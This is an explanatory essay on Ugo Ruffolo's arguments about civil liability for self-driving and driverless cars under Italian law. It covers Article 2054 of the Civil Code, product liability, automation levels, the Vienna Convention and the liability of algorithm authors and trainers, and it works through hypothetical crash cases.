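# Ugo Ruffolo on civil liability for self-driving cars

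## What has Ruffolo written on driverless cars, and which Italian rules does he start from?

Ugo Ruffolo is an Italian private-law scholar who has taught civil law at the University of Bologna. He argues that courts can close most of the supposed gaps in the law on artificial intelligence by interpreting existing rules, and that new legislation should deal mainly with technical standards.

Ruffolo's recurring example is the car that steers itself. When software drives a car into a pedestrian, the cost must fall on the person in the driving seat, the owner, the manufacturer, whoever wrote the software, or their insurers. Most of the Italian rules that determine who pays date from the Civil Code of 1942 or from a European directive of 1985, and Ruffolo thinks they are still adequate. He uses the English term *self-driving* for a car with a human aboard who can intervene, and *driverless* for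 one with no steering wheel or pedals.

### The writings

In 1976 Ruffolo published *La responsabilità vicaria*, in which he read Articles 2049 to 2054 of the Civil Code as a single body of rules. Those articles cover liability for harm caused by employees, dangerous activities, things in someone's custody, animals, buildings and vehicles. When he turned to artificial intelligence four decades later, he went back to the same six articles.

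Ruffolo edited the 2017 volume *Intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità* and contributed three chapters to it. One, starting at page 31, is about self-driving and driverless cars, and another is about medicine. The third lays foundations for a law of self-learning robotics, and its title raises the question of whether the law is heading towards an "algorithm liability" (direct liability of whoever devised a self-learning algorithm). Andrea Amidei, who later wrote with Ruffolo, contributed a chapter on the European rules.

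In 2019 Ruffolo and Enrico Al Mureden published an article in the law journal *Giurisprudenza italiana* comparing liability for autonomous vehicles in Italy and the United States. The same issue included a piece by Ruffolo alone on algorithm liability and one by Amidei on product liability in EU law. A chapter on the car industry followed in 2020 in *Intelligenza artificiale*, another collection Ruffolo edited, whose contributors included judges and company lawyers. A chapter on producing, owning and "driving" autonomous vehicles appeared in 2021 in his *XXVI lezioni di diritto dell'intelligenza artificiale*. Al Mureden wrote on the American system for the same book, and that year also published *Driverless car* with Guido Calabresi, the American judge and scholar who helped to found the economic analysis of accident law.

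Ruffolo brought his earlier work together in *Artificial Intelligence e responsabilità* (2022), an essay for a research project of ASTRID, an Italian foundation that studies public institutions. The eighth of its fifteen sections is about cars. The detailed account of his reasoning below is based on that essay; the 2017 car chapter is cited only for the questions in its headings. In *La sperimentazione della guida automatizzata* (2025), Al Mureden continues work on the subject by comparing the Italian and German approaches to testing automated driving.

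### What the 2017 chapter already asked

The chapter on cars has eight headings over about twenty pages, and they pose most of the later argument as a question. Ruffolo begins with the self-driving car as a case study in how the law deals with artificial intelligence, then argues for a systematic approach, and then asks whether the liability problems are too new for existing legal reasoning to handle. His wording strongly suggests he thinks they are not.

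The next page or so covers economic analysis, which judges a liability rule by its effect on the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. Three questions about the robot pilot follow: whether it has the same responsibilities as a human one, whether it may put the occupants' lives ahead of those of third parties, and whether anyone can plead the state of necessity, the legal justification for harming another person to escape grave and immediate danger.

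Ruffolo's longest passages deal with practical questions. He asks whether a driver who has assistance but can still correct the car is liable in the same way as a traditional driver. He then discusses the "traditional" liabilities of the manufacturer, owner and driver under Articles 2049 to 2054 and the product-liability rules, expressly for cars that are self-driving but not yet driverless.

His last heading covers concurrent liabilities and the network operator. A connected car may depend on outside data, so a network fault could cause a crash even when nothing is wrong with the car. The network operator seems to be the only topic missing from the car section of the 2022 essay, although connected roads are closer now than they were in 2017.

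### Why interpretation before legislation

Di Rosa writes that lawyers must choose between applying existing rules to automated driving and writing new ones. Ruffolo gives several reasons for starting with the existing rules.

One of Ruffolo's reasons for caution about new legislation is that continental codes aim at completeness and come with tools for reaching cases their drafters never imagined. These tools are literal, logical and systematic reading, analogy where the law permits it, general principles, and interpretation in the light of the constitution. On this view, a "gap" is often either something a court can resolve or something the legislature chose to leave alone. Another reason is that autonomous vehicles will share the road with ordinary ones for a long time, and during that period the old law will govern much of the new traffic whatever new rules are drafted. He also worries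 that an unnecessary new provision in a tightly connected code can change how others are read in ways nobody planned.

Ruffolo still wants legislation to set detailed technical rules for each sector, and he takes seriously the certification and registration of AI systems, on which he and Amidei wrote separately for the ASTRID project. He also accepts that product liability may need some additions or clarifications. He would leave the question of who pays to the general law.

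Ruffolo finds support in the direction of European policy. In February 2017 the European Parliament leaned towards new rules and raised the possibility of legal personality for robots, an idea he rejects. In July 2019 an expert group advising Italy's economic development ministry concluded that no new laws were needed, since Article 2050 of the Civil Code, on dangerous activities, could apply. In an October 2020 resolution, the Parliament said that well-functioning liability regimes did not need a full revision. The resolution supports him only in part, because it also called for specific and coordinated adjustments so that victims would not go without compensation. Ruffolo quotes both parts.

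His historical argument is more interesting, but it has a weakness. The Napoleonic Code of 1804 mentioned liability for things in one's keeping only in passing. French courts, with almost no help from the legislature, developed that phrase into a general liability that eventually covered factory machinery and motor cars. Ruffolo takes this as proof that a few old articles can cover the new machines of an industrial revolution. But Italian lawyers, as he recounts, were slow to read the old provision as liability without fault, so the drafters of the 1942 code wrote new articles for dangerous activities and for vehicles. The article at the centre of his case on cars was therefore itself written to deal with a new machine. That doesn't refute him, since a rule can outlast the technology it was written for, but it makes the French precedent a poor guide to what Italian courts will do without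 new legislation.

### Article 2054

The article has four paragraphs, each with a different job.

1. The driver (*conducente*) of a vehicle that does not run on rails must compensate harm to people or property caused by the vehicle's circulation, unless the driver proves having done everything possible to avoid it.
2. When vehicles collide, the court presumes, until someone proves otherwise, that each driver contributed equally to the damage each vehicle suffered.
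3. The owner is jointly liable with the driver, unless the owner proves that the vehicle was on the road against the owner's will. A usufructuary (someone with a legal right to use another's property), or a buyer whose seller keeps title until full payment, takes the owner's place.
4. In every case, these same people are liable for harm that results from defects in the vehicle's construction or from poor maintenance.

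The first paragraph reverses the usual burden of proof, so a driver who injures a pedestrian has to prove, to a demanding standard, that they were not careless. The second matters when nobody can reconstruct a crash. If two cars collide at a junction, for example, each driver can then recover half of their loss from the other. The third makes the driver and the owner jointly liable, so the victim can claim the whole sum from either, and the two then divide it between themselves.

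The fourth paragraph goes further than the others, because proof of careful driving is no defence to it. If a brake fails through a manufacturing fault, the driver and the owner must pay the victim even though neither could have known. This is strict liability, a duty to compensate that does not depend on fault, and Ruffolo leans on it heavily for cars whose "construction" includes software. (His 2022 essay cites the rule as the second paragraph of the article. In the code it is the fourth.)

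The open word is *conducente*. The code does not define it, and in 1942 it had no need to.

### The manufacturer and the insurer

Product liability applies alongside Article 2054 but makes the manufacturer liable. Italy adopted these rules from Directive 85/374, and they are now in the Consumer Code, from Article 114 onwards. The victim must prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but not the manufacturer's fault. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect of it. The rules cover death, injury and damage to property other than the product itself, but only if that property is meant for private use, so they don't cover damage to a firm's delivery van.

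Of the manufacturer's defences in Article 118, the most important for software is the development-risk defence, which frees the manufacturer from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of knowledge when the product went on sale. A victim has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and the manufacturer's identity, but the right lapses ten years after the product went on the market. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive only for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so cars already sold stay under the old rules.

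Insurers pay the compensation in most road accidents. The Insurance Code of 2005 requires every vehicle on the road to have liability cover, and it gives the victim a direct claim against the insurer of the vehicle responsible, up to the sum insured. The insurer cannot use defences from its contract with the policyholder against the victim, though it may recover the money from the policyholder afterwards. A guarantee fund pays when the vehicle is uninsured or unidentified. Ruffolo's proposals on insurance go beyond liability cover because it pays only when someone is legally responsible for the accident.

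### Levels of automation

Lawyers and engineers sort these cars by a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 0 the human does all the driving. At level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, but at both levels the human must watch the road. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions and the human may look away, but must take over when the system signals. A level 4 car needs no human help within its permitted area or conditions, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere.

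Ruffolo's two terms fit this scale only roughly. He speaks of levels 2 and 3 when he describes the self-driving car, and he identifies the driverless car with level 5, the one "without steering wheel and pedals". SAE, however, defines its levels by what the system can do, regardless of the car's controls. A level 4 robotaxi may have a steering wheel and nobody behind it. Companies are now trying to put such vehicles on European streets, and neither of his terms quite covers them.

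### What may use Italian roads in late 2026

Private motorists in Italy can use driver assistance only up to level 2. Pellegatta (2019), in *Autonomous Driving and Civil Liability*, considers these systems fully compatible with existing Italian law because a human is still driving.

On 20 November 2026 the transport ministry authorised Tesla Assisted Driving, the most capable of these systems, which steers, changes lanes, follows a route and parks under human supervision. According to Il Post's *In Italia è stata approvata la guida semiautonoma delle Tesla* (2026), Italy used a provisional national approval, which EU states can grant while common rules are pending, and became the twelfth country to accept the system; the Netherlands was the first. Tesla had not yet switched the software on or given a date for doing so. Tesla says the driver must watch the road and always remains responsible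 for the vehicle, as quoted in Sky TG24's *Tesla, da Mit ok a omologazione provvisoria sistema guida assistita* (2026).

Anything more automated runs only as a test. The Ministero delle Infrastrutture e dei Trasporti's *Modalità attuative e strumenti operativi della sperimentazione su strada* (2018), known as the Smart Road decree, governs these tests and provides for a supervisor to watch over the automated system. The ministry has authorised test vehicles one by one, according to il Giornale's *Guida autonoma, le nuove norme stradali in Italia* (2026). These tests are small in scale. The first in open traffic on the Naples ring road, in April 2025, covered three kilometres with a car from the Politecnico di Milano, according to Ferrovie.it's *Sulla Tangenziale di Napoli primo test auto a guida autonoma* (2025). In June 2026 the ministry certified that road under the 2018 decree as Italy's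 first Smart Road, according to Agenzia Vista (2026).

In mid-October 2026, the Council of Ministers approved a draft Highway Code that would bring automation levels 3 to 5 into Italian traffic law for the first time. Article 87 of the draft allows remote control of automated vehicles but leaves the conditions to a decree that does not yet exist. Until it does, every such vehicle must have a person aboard. Il Post's *Il governo non vuole che le auto a guida autonoma siano troppo* (2026) reports that this would prevent the Milan start-up Niulinx from operating its service, in which cars are supposed to drive empty to the customer at no more than 30 kilometres an hour.

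The draft also treats the remote controller as a traditional driver, even while the car drives itself. The government is therefore prepared to settle by statute at least part of the question of who is driving, which Ruffolo would leave to interpretation. Parliamentary committees may comment on the text, but their comments don't bind the government. The final version, due by 13 March 2027, may be less strict, since Motorionline's *Guida autonoma* (2026) reported after the Tesla approval that the ministry wants to revise the rules to make room for level 4 and robotaxis.

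## Who answers for the car: the driver, the owner or the car itself?

Ruffolo begins his account of automated cars by comparing them to horse-drawn carts. For thousands of years, he writes, people travelled behind a being with its own intelligence, usually an ox or a horse and sometimes a slave or a rickshaw puller. Drivers gained complete control over the pulling force only in the last century or so, with steam and then the internal combustion engine. A carter held the reins loosely while the horse kept to the road, went round obstacles, stopped when it had to and perhaps found its own way home. Someone using a level 2 or 3 car holds the steering wheel in much the same way.

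A carter was liable for his own conduct if he drove recklessly, and as the horse's custodian if it misbehaved. Ruffolo holds the user of an automated car liable in the same two ways, for their own driving and for the behaviour of whatever intelligence moves the vehicle. His examples are a car that fails to detect a red light, one that fails to detect a pedestrian away from the crossing, and one that fails to detect a lorry the colour of the sky, which he associates with Google, Uber and Tesla respectively.

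A 1976 judgment of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, supports Ruffolo. It defined the *conducente* (driver) as anyone at the controls of a vehicle "of animal or mechanical traction", so the term already covered people driving carts as well as cars. The definition appears in *Responsabilità extracontrattuale per danni derivanti dalla circolazione di veicoli guidati o assistiti*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Al Mureden, Zimatore (2024).

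Still, the comparison explains less than it seems to. The code's rule for horses is Article 2052, on animals, and Ruffolo himself thinks courts cannot use it for artificial intelligence. He prefers Article 2051, on things in someone's custody. A horse also had no manufacturer, so the comparison can show why a user might answer for something that partly steers itself, but not how the user and the maker should divide the loss, for which Ruffolo needs the text of Article 2054.

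### Why liability moves only partly to the manufacturer

Ruffolo only partly accepts the common view among lawyers that liability will pass to the manufacturer as software takes over the driving. His main reason is the last paragraph of Article 2054, which covers construction defects. If the software is part of the car's construction, the driver and the owner are also liable to the victim for a fault in it, however careful they were.

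He adds that this liability is heavier than the manufacturer's own. It covers damage to business property, and it applies even where the manufacturer could plead a statutory defence, especially the development-risk defence. The wording may create a further difference. Article 2054 uses *vizi*, the code's word for faults in goods sold, while product liability law uses *difetto*, which concerns safety. A fault in the sales-law sense can be anything that makes a thing unfit for its purpose, so a victim might find it easier to prove. Ruffolo mentions this point but does not develop it.

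Other scholars dislike the result. Zimatore reports the view of Carlo Castronovo, a leading writer on civil liability, that making drivers and owners bear the risk of construction defects was hard to accept in the past and is harder now. Antonio Albanese finds it paradoxical that the owner alone used to be strictly liable, but he accepts the rule today because the manufacturer is also liable and should bear the final cost. Pellegatta (2026) writes in *Veicoli a guida automatizzata* that the paragraph originally protected manufacturers, since it gave victims an owner to sue instead.

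Ruffolo's economic argument conflicts with his position here. He warns that moving product risks onto owners and users would discourage people from buying automated cars, but the defects paragraph already puts those risks on them initially. The burden is lighter in practice because the owner's compulsory insurer normally pays the victim, and the owner or insurer can then claim the money back from the manufacturer. Pellegatta expects such claims to become routine. Albanese thinks an owner whose car caused harm purely through a construction defect should end up paying nothing.

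That works only where the manufacturer is liable. If the defect was undiscoverable, or the damage was to a company's goods, product liability gives the owner's insurer nothing to recover, which is also why Ruffolo finds the owner's liability heavier in these cases. Unless the insurer can prove that the manufacturer was at fault or find some other legal ground, the loss stays on the owner's side. The rule is good for victims, but it is harsher on owners than the prospect of recovering the money suggests.

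### How much attention the driver owes

Ruffolo quotes the Austrian scholar Ernst Karner, who holds that a person's duty of care falls as a system's autonomy rises. Ruffolo agrees only up to a point. At levels 2 and 3, the human has to step in on noticing a problem or when the car signals one. Responding promptly requires constant attention, which he suspects is harder to maintain than in ordinary driving because it is easier to drift off and react late. He concludes that driving will be easier but must be no less attentive.

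The research Zimatore collects supports the worry. People are bad at monitoring a task in which nothing happens, and a distracted driver may need up to 25 seconds to regain full control. At the Italian motorway limit of 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 900 metres in that time. He also reports that many manufacturers have preferred to skip level 3 for this reason and wait until they can sell more automated cars.

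As a legal standard, though, Ruffolo's formula fits level 2 much better than level 3. The attraction of a level 3 car is that the human may look away, so a court that demanded constant attention would be faulting people for using the car as its makers intended. At level 3, a more workable duty would be to stay fit to take over and to do so promptly on request.

According to Zimatore, if the car asks the human to take over and the human is too slow, the human has not done everything possible and is liable under the first paragraph of Article 2054. If the driving system and the warning both fail, he thinks it unreasonable to blame someone who was entitled to rely on them. The victim still has a claim if the failure counts as a construction defect, because the driver and the owner are then strictly liable under the last paragraph. In that case, the standard of care at level 3 matters less to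 the victim than one might expect.

The reverse problem arises when a car's software overrides the driver's attempt to correct it. Ruffolo gives two examples from aviation. In the 2018 Boeing crash in Indonesia, as he describes it, the automatic system defeated the pilots' attempts to save the aircraft. Some years earlier, a young pilot in the Lufthansa group had flown a passenger plane into a mountain, and many people asked why the computer had not stopped him. Car designers must also decide whether the human or the software has final control, and Ruffolo doesn't say which they should choose. On his reading of Article 2054, a driver whose correct manoeuvre was blocked by the software would seem to have a good defence under the first paragraph but none under the last.

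### A lorry the colour of the sky

All four paragraphs are relevant to a crash like his third example. Suppose Bruno lends Anna a level 2 car. The car is steering itself and keeping its speed on a bright afternoon when a lorry with a pale trailer turns across the road. The software fails to distinguish the trailer from the sky, so the car doesn't brake and hits the lorry. The lorry driver breaks an arm, and the crash destroys a load of furniture belonging to a shop.

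1. Anna must compensate the lorry driver and the shop unless she proves that she did everything possible to avoid the crash. At level 2 she had to watch the road, so it is no defence that the software missed the trailer. If she was looking at her phone, she loses.
2. Because two vehicles collided, the court presumes that both drivers contributed equally until someone proves otherwise. If repairs cost €40,000 for the lorry and €20,000 for the car, and nobody can establish who was to blame, Anna's side owes €20,000 and the lorry's side owes €10,000. Evidence that the lorry failed to give way, or that Anna never touched the brake, would change the shares.
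3. Bruno is liable jointly with Anna. He could escape by proving that the car was on the road against his will, but he lent it to her.
4. Now suppose Anna proves that she was watching, braked at once and still could not stop. That answers the claim under the first paragraph. If the software's failure was a construction defect and caused the crash, she and Bruno must pay all the same, and they must pay for the furniture too, although it is business property.

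The last step is the weakest because its condition may not be met. A level 2 system is an aid with known limits, and the manufacturer will say that it told drivers to watch for this kind of thing. The failure might then be an ordinary limit of the product, which would leave the victims with the claim based on Anna's driving. Pellegatta similarly observes that in present-day cases, while a human keeps control, courts will tend to attribute a crash to that person's conduct rather than to the manufacturer in all but extreme situations.

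Guido Calabresi and Enrico Al Mureden think that if Article 2054 stays in force, its first paragraph will lose its central place as the human role shrinks, and its last will cover more accidents. This fits Ruffolo's reading well. They also revive the jurist Guido Alpa's suggestion from the 1970s that the last paragraph could support a claim against the manufacturer. A court would have to be bold to accept this, since the paragraph refers to the people already named in the article and the manufacturer is not one of them.

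They also point out a gap that doesn't show up in the lorry example. Suppose Bruno is driving his own car, alone, and the software steers it into a wall. As both owner and driver, he is the liable party under Article 2054 and has no claim under it for his own injuries. His compensation therefore depends on the manufacturer's liability. Blameless owners will be in this position more often as software does more of the driving, and Ruffolo's emphasis on the strict liability of drivers and owners does not help them.

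### Does a level 5 car have a driver?

Ruffolo says that even a level 5 car, which needs no one at the wheel, has a *conducente* (driver), the "human in command". He bases this on the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which he says requires a driver.

Article 8 of the Convention required every moving vehicle to have a driver and the driver to keep control of it at all times. A first amendment, in force since March 2016, allowed systems that influence the driving if they meet international technical rules or if the driver can override or switch them off. It still assumed that the vehicle had a human driver.

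A later amendment, Article 34 bis, undermines his argument. Under the English text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021), the requirement of a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while the car is using an automated driving system that complies with national technical regulations, any applicable international instrument on vehicles and equipment, and national legislation on how such vehicles operate. This applies only within the territory of the state whose national rules govern the system. The treaty record for the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic*, to which Italy is a party, dates the proposal to 14 January 2021 and the notice of its acceptance to 21 January 2022. According to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention*, in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, the amendment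 entered into force on 14 July 2022. The text was therefore public before Ruffolo's essay appeared, but he does not take it into account.

In Italy his conclusion still holds, but only because the legislature has not acted. Campaci (2025), in *Profili di responsabilità connessi alla diffusione e allo sviluppo di sistemi*, explains that Article 34 bis has no practical effect until a state adopts its own legislation, and that Article 46 of the Italian Highway Code still defines vehicles as machines "driven by man". Until Italy adopts such legislation, the old requirement of a driver stands, but level 5 cars can't go into ordinary use either. Once Parliament passes the legislation that lets them onto the road, it can satisfy the Convention without a human driver, so the argument from Vienna will fail just as these cars come into use and people begin to need it.

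The amendment can also be read as keeping the requirement and adding another way to meet it. The UK government (2021) read it this way, as clarifying how states can continue to ensure that every vehicle has a driver. Even on that reading, a requirement "deemed to be satisfied" doesn't make a passenger the driver. And because the Convention deals with traffic rules, a person who counts as a driver under it is not necessarily the *conducente* who must pay under the Civil Code.

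Recent Italian scholars mostly disagree with him about level 5. Campaci considers it uncontroversial that the first paragraph of Article 2054 applies up to level 3, but she argues that at levels 4 and 5 a person who cannot intervene cannot be held liable. She notes that the law could instead treat whoever activates the system as the driver, as German law does. A fully automated car might carry only parcels, and Zimatore compares any occupant to a taxi passenger, who may choose the destination, ask for the scenic route or tell the driver to slow down without becoming the driver.

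Pellegatta describes liability shifting from the owner and driver to the owner and producer, and sees difficulties in treating either the system or its maker as the *conducente*. He has argued elsewhere that the first paragraph cannot apply while an automated system is in control, even at level 3, so he is an exception to the agreement Campaci reports.

It is unclear whether the owner is still liable under the third paragraph when there is no driver, because that paragraph makes the owner liable jointly "with the driver". On Pellegatta's approach, which fits the wording better, there is then nobody for the owner to be liable with. Campaci sets out another reading, which better serves the aim of protecting victims, in which the owner is liable because of the link with the vehicle and so remains liable without a driver. On either reading, victims can still claim against the owner for construction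 defects and perhaps, because the owner is the car's custodian under Article 2051, for other harm it causes.

The label *conducente* (driver) therefore matters most for an occupant with no controls. Under the first paragraph, that person could usually show having done everything possible to avoid the damage, but this defence is unavailable under the last paragraph. If the occupant were the *conducente*, someone who hired a robotaxi for ten minutes would be strictly liable for defects in how its manufacturer built it. Ruffolo is unlikely to want this, and "human in command" might instead mean a remote operator, whom the government's draft Highway Code would also treat as a driver.

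The existing rules for tests show that the law can make someone responsible for a self-driving car without calling them its driver. Zimatore explains that under the Smart Road decree, the supervisor of a test vehicle becomes its driver only when they take manual control, but is responsible for it in both manual and automated modes. He finds this reasonable for professionals during trials but would not extend it to the general public.

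### Could the car itself be liable?

Zimatore also considers the bolder view that the software is the *conducente* (driver). If the law gave the software legal personality, it would owe compensation from its own assets, and it should be able to prove, as a human can, that it did everything possible to avoid the damage. He finds it more plausible that software remains a thing, in which case its producer should be liable for it.

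Ruffolo rejects electronic personality as a way of compensating victims because it would limit how much they could collect. A company or a robot with its own legal personality has its own assets, and a creditor can collect no more than those assets. At present a victim can pursue the manufacturer, the owner, the user and sometimes whoever trained the system, each liable without limit and sometimes all together. If the machine alone were liable, the victim could collect only from whatever fund someone had set aside for it, which would often be small, while people with more money would owe nothing. Ruffolo compares this to Roman law, under which a master could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to run a business. In his view, people harmed by slaves did better when the law let them pursue the master.

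The objection is strong if the machine is liable instead of people, but weaker if it is liable alongside them. If the software became the *conducente* and Article 2054 were otherwise unchanged, the third paragraph would make the owner jointly liable with it, and the manufacturer would remain liable for defects. A legislature could also require a minimum fund or insurance. But the victim would then rely on the owner, the manufacturer and an insurer, as now, and it is difficult to see what the machine's legal personality would add.

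## When does the manufacturer or the author of the algorithm pay?

If the machine itself is not liable for a software failure, its makers have to be held liable some other way, usually through product liability. But product liability is harder to apply to software that keeps learning. The person who devised the learning method may work for neither the carmaker nor its software supplier, and the behaviour that injures someone may not have existed when the car left the factory.

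### The algorithm as a component

Ruffolo treats a self-learning algorithm as a component in its own right and its author as the producer of that component. Someone who supplies an ordinary algorithm, which on its own is only a procedure or a formula, is not normally liable to third parties for what others build with it. Ruffolo thinks a self-learning algorithm is different because it shapes what the product becomes as well as what it is at the start. Without it, the car's software would work quite differently or not at all. Since the Consumer Code already makes component producers liable to victims, the algorithm's author would owe compensation directly to an injured pedestrian, and not only to the client who ordered the work. Ruffolo calls this algorithm liability (*responsabilità da algoritmo*).

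The argument assumes that software is a product. The code defines a product as a movable good and expressly includes electricity, and Ruffolo relies on scholars who treat software the same way. Campaci reports that most Italian scholars took the opposite view under the old rules. A 2021 judgment of the EU Court of Justice, C-65/20, also poses a problem for his argument, although he cites it only on another point. An Austrian newspaper had printed bad advice about treating pain with grated horseradish, and a reader who followed it was hurt. The Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A driving algorithm is much more closely tied to its product, since the car can't drive itself without it, but the case shows that ideas do not become components just because a physical object carries them.

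Ruffolo argues that whoever gives a machine the ability to learn should also build in barriers that stop it from learning unlawful behaviour. An algorithm without these barriers is a defective component, and it makes the car defective too. He limits the barriers to compliance with the law and leaves out moral choices.

This has a practical advantage that Ruffolo doesn't state. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. If a car learns after two years to roll through stop signs, the behaviour is new, but the car already lacked a barrier against it when it was sold. The idea helps less with failures of perception, because a rule against hitting lorries doesn't help if the car mistakes a lorry for sky.

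In *Le intelligenze artificiali tra responsabilità civile e sicurezza sociale* (2020), Procida Mirabelli di Lauro takes much the same view of defects as Ruffolo. He considers absent or failed safety blocks a defect in themselves, even if a hacker caused the failure. He is more concerned than Ruffolo with how the victim can prove a defect. Andrea Amidei, whose 2019 article he quotes, observes that even the people who design and train a deep-learning system often cannot explain its decisions. Amidei adds that two identical cars may come to behave differently as each learns from its own use, so comparing a faulty car with others of the same model may reveal little.

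Procida Mirabelli di Lauro concludes that victims should only have to show that the car, in normal use, behaved abnormally and caused the harm. Italy's Court of Cassation accepted something close to this in 2007, but its prevailing case law requires proof of the defect itself. In a 2017 case about a vaccine and multiple sclerosis, however, the EU Court let national judges infer both defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even though medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link.

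### The trainer

The trainer teaches the system by feeding it data or exposing it to experiences that influence it. Ruffolo would make trainers liable alongside the manufacturer, mainly under Article 2051 of the Civil Code, on things in custody, but also under Article 2050 where the activity is dangerous, or under the general rule on fault. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro considers the trainer a service provider, so the 1985 directive does not apply to it. A victim relying on that directive would sue the carmaker, which could then recover from the trainer under their contract. He also leaves open the possibility that the victim could sue the trainer directly under Article 2050 or 2051, depending on the facts.

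Custody is a doubtful basis for holding most trainers liable. It depends on actual control over the thing, and a firm that tuned a driving model two years ago has no control over a car that uses it today. The case is stronger against a company that keeps updating the car remotely. French law offers some support, because its courts and scholars have divided custody between the person responsible for a thing's internal structure and the person directing its use. Ruffolo notes that French theory used this division to make manufacturers liable for products they no longer held. Italian courts would have to apply the same division to software.

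His definition of the trainer is also very wide. If a car learns from the way its owner drives, the owner is exposing it to formative experience and so may count as a trainer.

### How development risk could become a danger

Even if a victim proves a defect, the producer may escape liability through the development-risk defence. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro thinks that applying this defence to AI would amount to a general exemption from liability. He points out that the Italian cases on defective products concern ovens, bleach, tanning gel and hair dye, not machines that act autonomously. He would place the risk on everyone in the chain of production. But the defence in Article 118 makes no exception for intelligent products, and he does not explain how a court could ignore that defence.

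Ruffolo tries to get around it through Article 2050. Under that article, anyone who causes harm through an activity that is dangerous by its nature or because of the means used must pay unless they prove that they took all suitable measures to prevent the harm.

1. Courts have not traditionally treated carmaking as a dangerous activity, but such classifications can change. They changed for blood transfusions and blood products when HIV appeared. Courts have also applied the article to producers when the danger of the activity passes into the product, as with gas cylinders, fireworks and tobacco.
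2. Automation makes cars safer overall, by up to 90 per cent on the figure he uses, but more dangerous in particular situations, such as when a pedestrian steps into the road away from a crossing.
3. Software improves faster than cars wear out, so many cars remain in lawful use after they have become technically outdated and comparatively unsafe. A high risk that defects will come to light only later is itself a danger.
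4. The development risk that excuses the manufacturer under product liability therefore exposes it under Article 2050.

The second step would be difficult for a judge to take. A judge who compared the two kinds of car as a whole would find the automated one less dangerous than the ordinary one, and the courts never classed the manufacture of ordinary cars as dangerous. Ruffolo therefore needs the court to consider the pedestrian's situation separately. Campaci reports that in a 2024 book with Amidei, Ruffolo instead located the danger in the interaction between one AI system and others like it. That account fits dense connected traffic better than a single automated car on a country road. The second step is also hard to reconcile with Ruffolo's statement that economic analysis favours leaving manufacturers' strict liability unchanged, since a second, harsher regime would change it considerably.

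The fourth step has a larger gap. Ruffolo says courts should judge the suitability of the measures by the knowledge and technology available when the manufacturer made or sold the product. A manufacturer that did everything then possible would escape liability under Article 2050 too, so the article does not make manufacturers liable for every undiscoverable defect. Article 2050 still helps victims because the manufacturer must prove that it took suitable precautions, and one that left out a suitable measure pays even for harm the measure would not have prevented.

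Procida Mirabelli di Lauro can fill that gap, although Ruffolo's essay lists him in a footnote among the critics of Article 2050 for calling it a rather disappointing text. He objects to the drafting because the legislators of 1942 wanted a rule halfway between fault and strict liability and, in his view, wrote an ambiguous sentence. He also says that dangerous activities must now include AI, and that the article suits dangerous AI much better than product liability does.

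He also reads the defence more strictly than Ruffolo does. He says that in practice courts accept almost nothing less than an outside event that breaks the causal link, and that they often treat the accident itself as proof that the precautions were inadequate. On that reading, development risk is no excuse. He therefore supplies the premise that Ruffolo's conclusion needs, although he is supposed to be a critic of Ruffolo.

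The two men also agree that Article 2051 can apply to intelligent things. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro prefers it for the relationship between a user and autonomous software. The user is the custodian and pays unless an external, unforeseeable and unavoidable event caused the harm. Strange behaviour that the software has learned would presumably not count as external, because it comes from inside the thing. For cars, applying Article 2051 mostly adds another claim against the owner's side, which is already liable for construction defects under Article 2054. It does little to move the cost to the manufacturer.

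### A car overtaken by better software

Suppose Anna bought a car in 2024 with the best pedestrian detection available that year. A new generation of systems, released in 2026, reliably recognises people in dark clothes crossing unlit roads. Early in 2027 Anna's car, still running the old system, hits Carlo as he crosses an unlit road away from any pedestrian crossing. He sues the manufacturer.

Under product liability, the safety that people could expect of Anna's car depends partly on when it went on sale. Under the Consumer Code, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The manufacturer may therefore win without any special defence. If Carlo proves a defect, but nobody could have discovered it in 2024, the development-risk defence defeats his claim.

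Under Article 2050, the claimant would use the new generation as evidence, since Ruffolo thinks a safer successor can indicate that making the older product was dangerous. If the court agrees, the manufacturer must justify its precautions. Having the best software of 2024 is a strong defence under Ruffolo's test, but perhaps not a complete one. If the company neglected a suitable measure, such as making the system updatable or switching it off on unlit roads, it pays. On the stricter reading, it would probably pay even if it had taken every such measure, because a pedestrian's crossing in the wrong place, though careless, is foreseeable.

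### Can Carlo bring both claims?

The manufacturer will object that EU law doesn't let Italy run a second system of strict liability for defective products. In C-183/00, decided in 2002, a Spanish patient infected with hepatitis C through a transfusion wanted to rely on an older national law that was more generous than the 1985 directive. The EU Court held that a state could not keep a general regime for defective products that differed from the directive. Victims could still bring claims on a different basis, such as fault or a warranty against hidden defects. The Court repeated this in C-65/20, the horseradish case.

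Ruffolo treats fault and warranty as mere examples. In his view, Article 2050 has a different basis because it concerns danger, which can exist without a defect, and because the manufacturer must prove something different to escape liability. He adds that the opposite view leads to an absurd result. If the accident damaged a company's van, the company could use Article 2050, because product liability doesn't cover business property. A consumer whose private car suffered the same damage would have only product liability, which is sometimes the weaker claim.

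Procida Mirabelli di Lauro agrees and cites Italian case law that allows a victim to combine different grounds of liability. He also cites a 2009 EU judgment, C-285/08, which allowed national law to provide compensation for damage to professional property. That judgment confirms the unequal treatment Ruffolo complains of, but it also suggests that the inequality follows from the directive's limited scope. It does not prove that the directive allows the consumer's second claim.

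On the opposing reading, product liability excludes any other regime that rests on the same basis. Ruffolo's argument is open to this objection. If carmaking is dangerous because undiscoverable defects are likely, then Carlo's claim under Article 2050 also rests on defects. The 1985 directive also allowed each state to abolish the development-risk defence, and Italy kept it, so a court that used Article 2050 to get round the defence would be undoing Italy's choice.

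Carlo would do better to argue that the car worked as designed and that the design allowed too much danger for people outside crossings. That claim doesn't depend on a defect, and I think it is the one most likely to succeed.

 He would still have to persuade the court that a car safer than its predecessors is dangerous.

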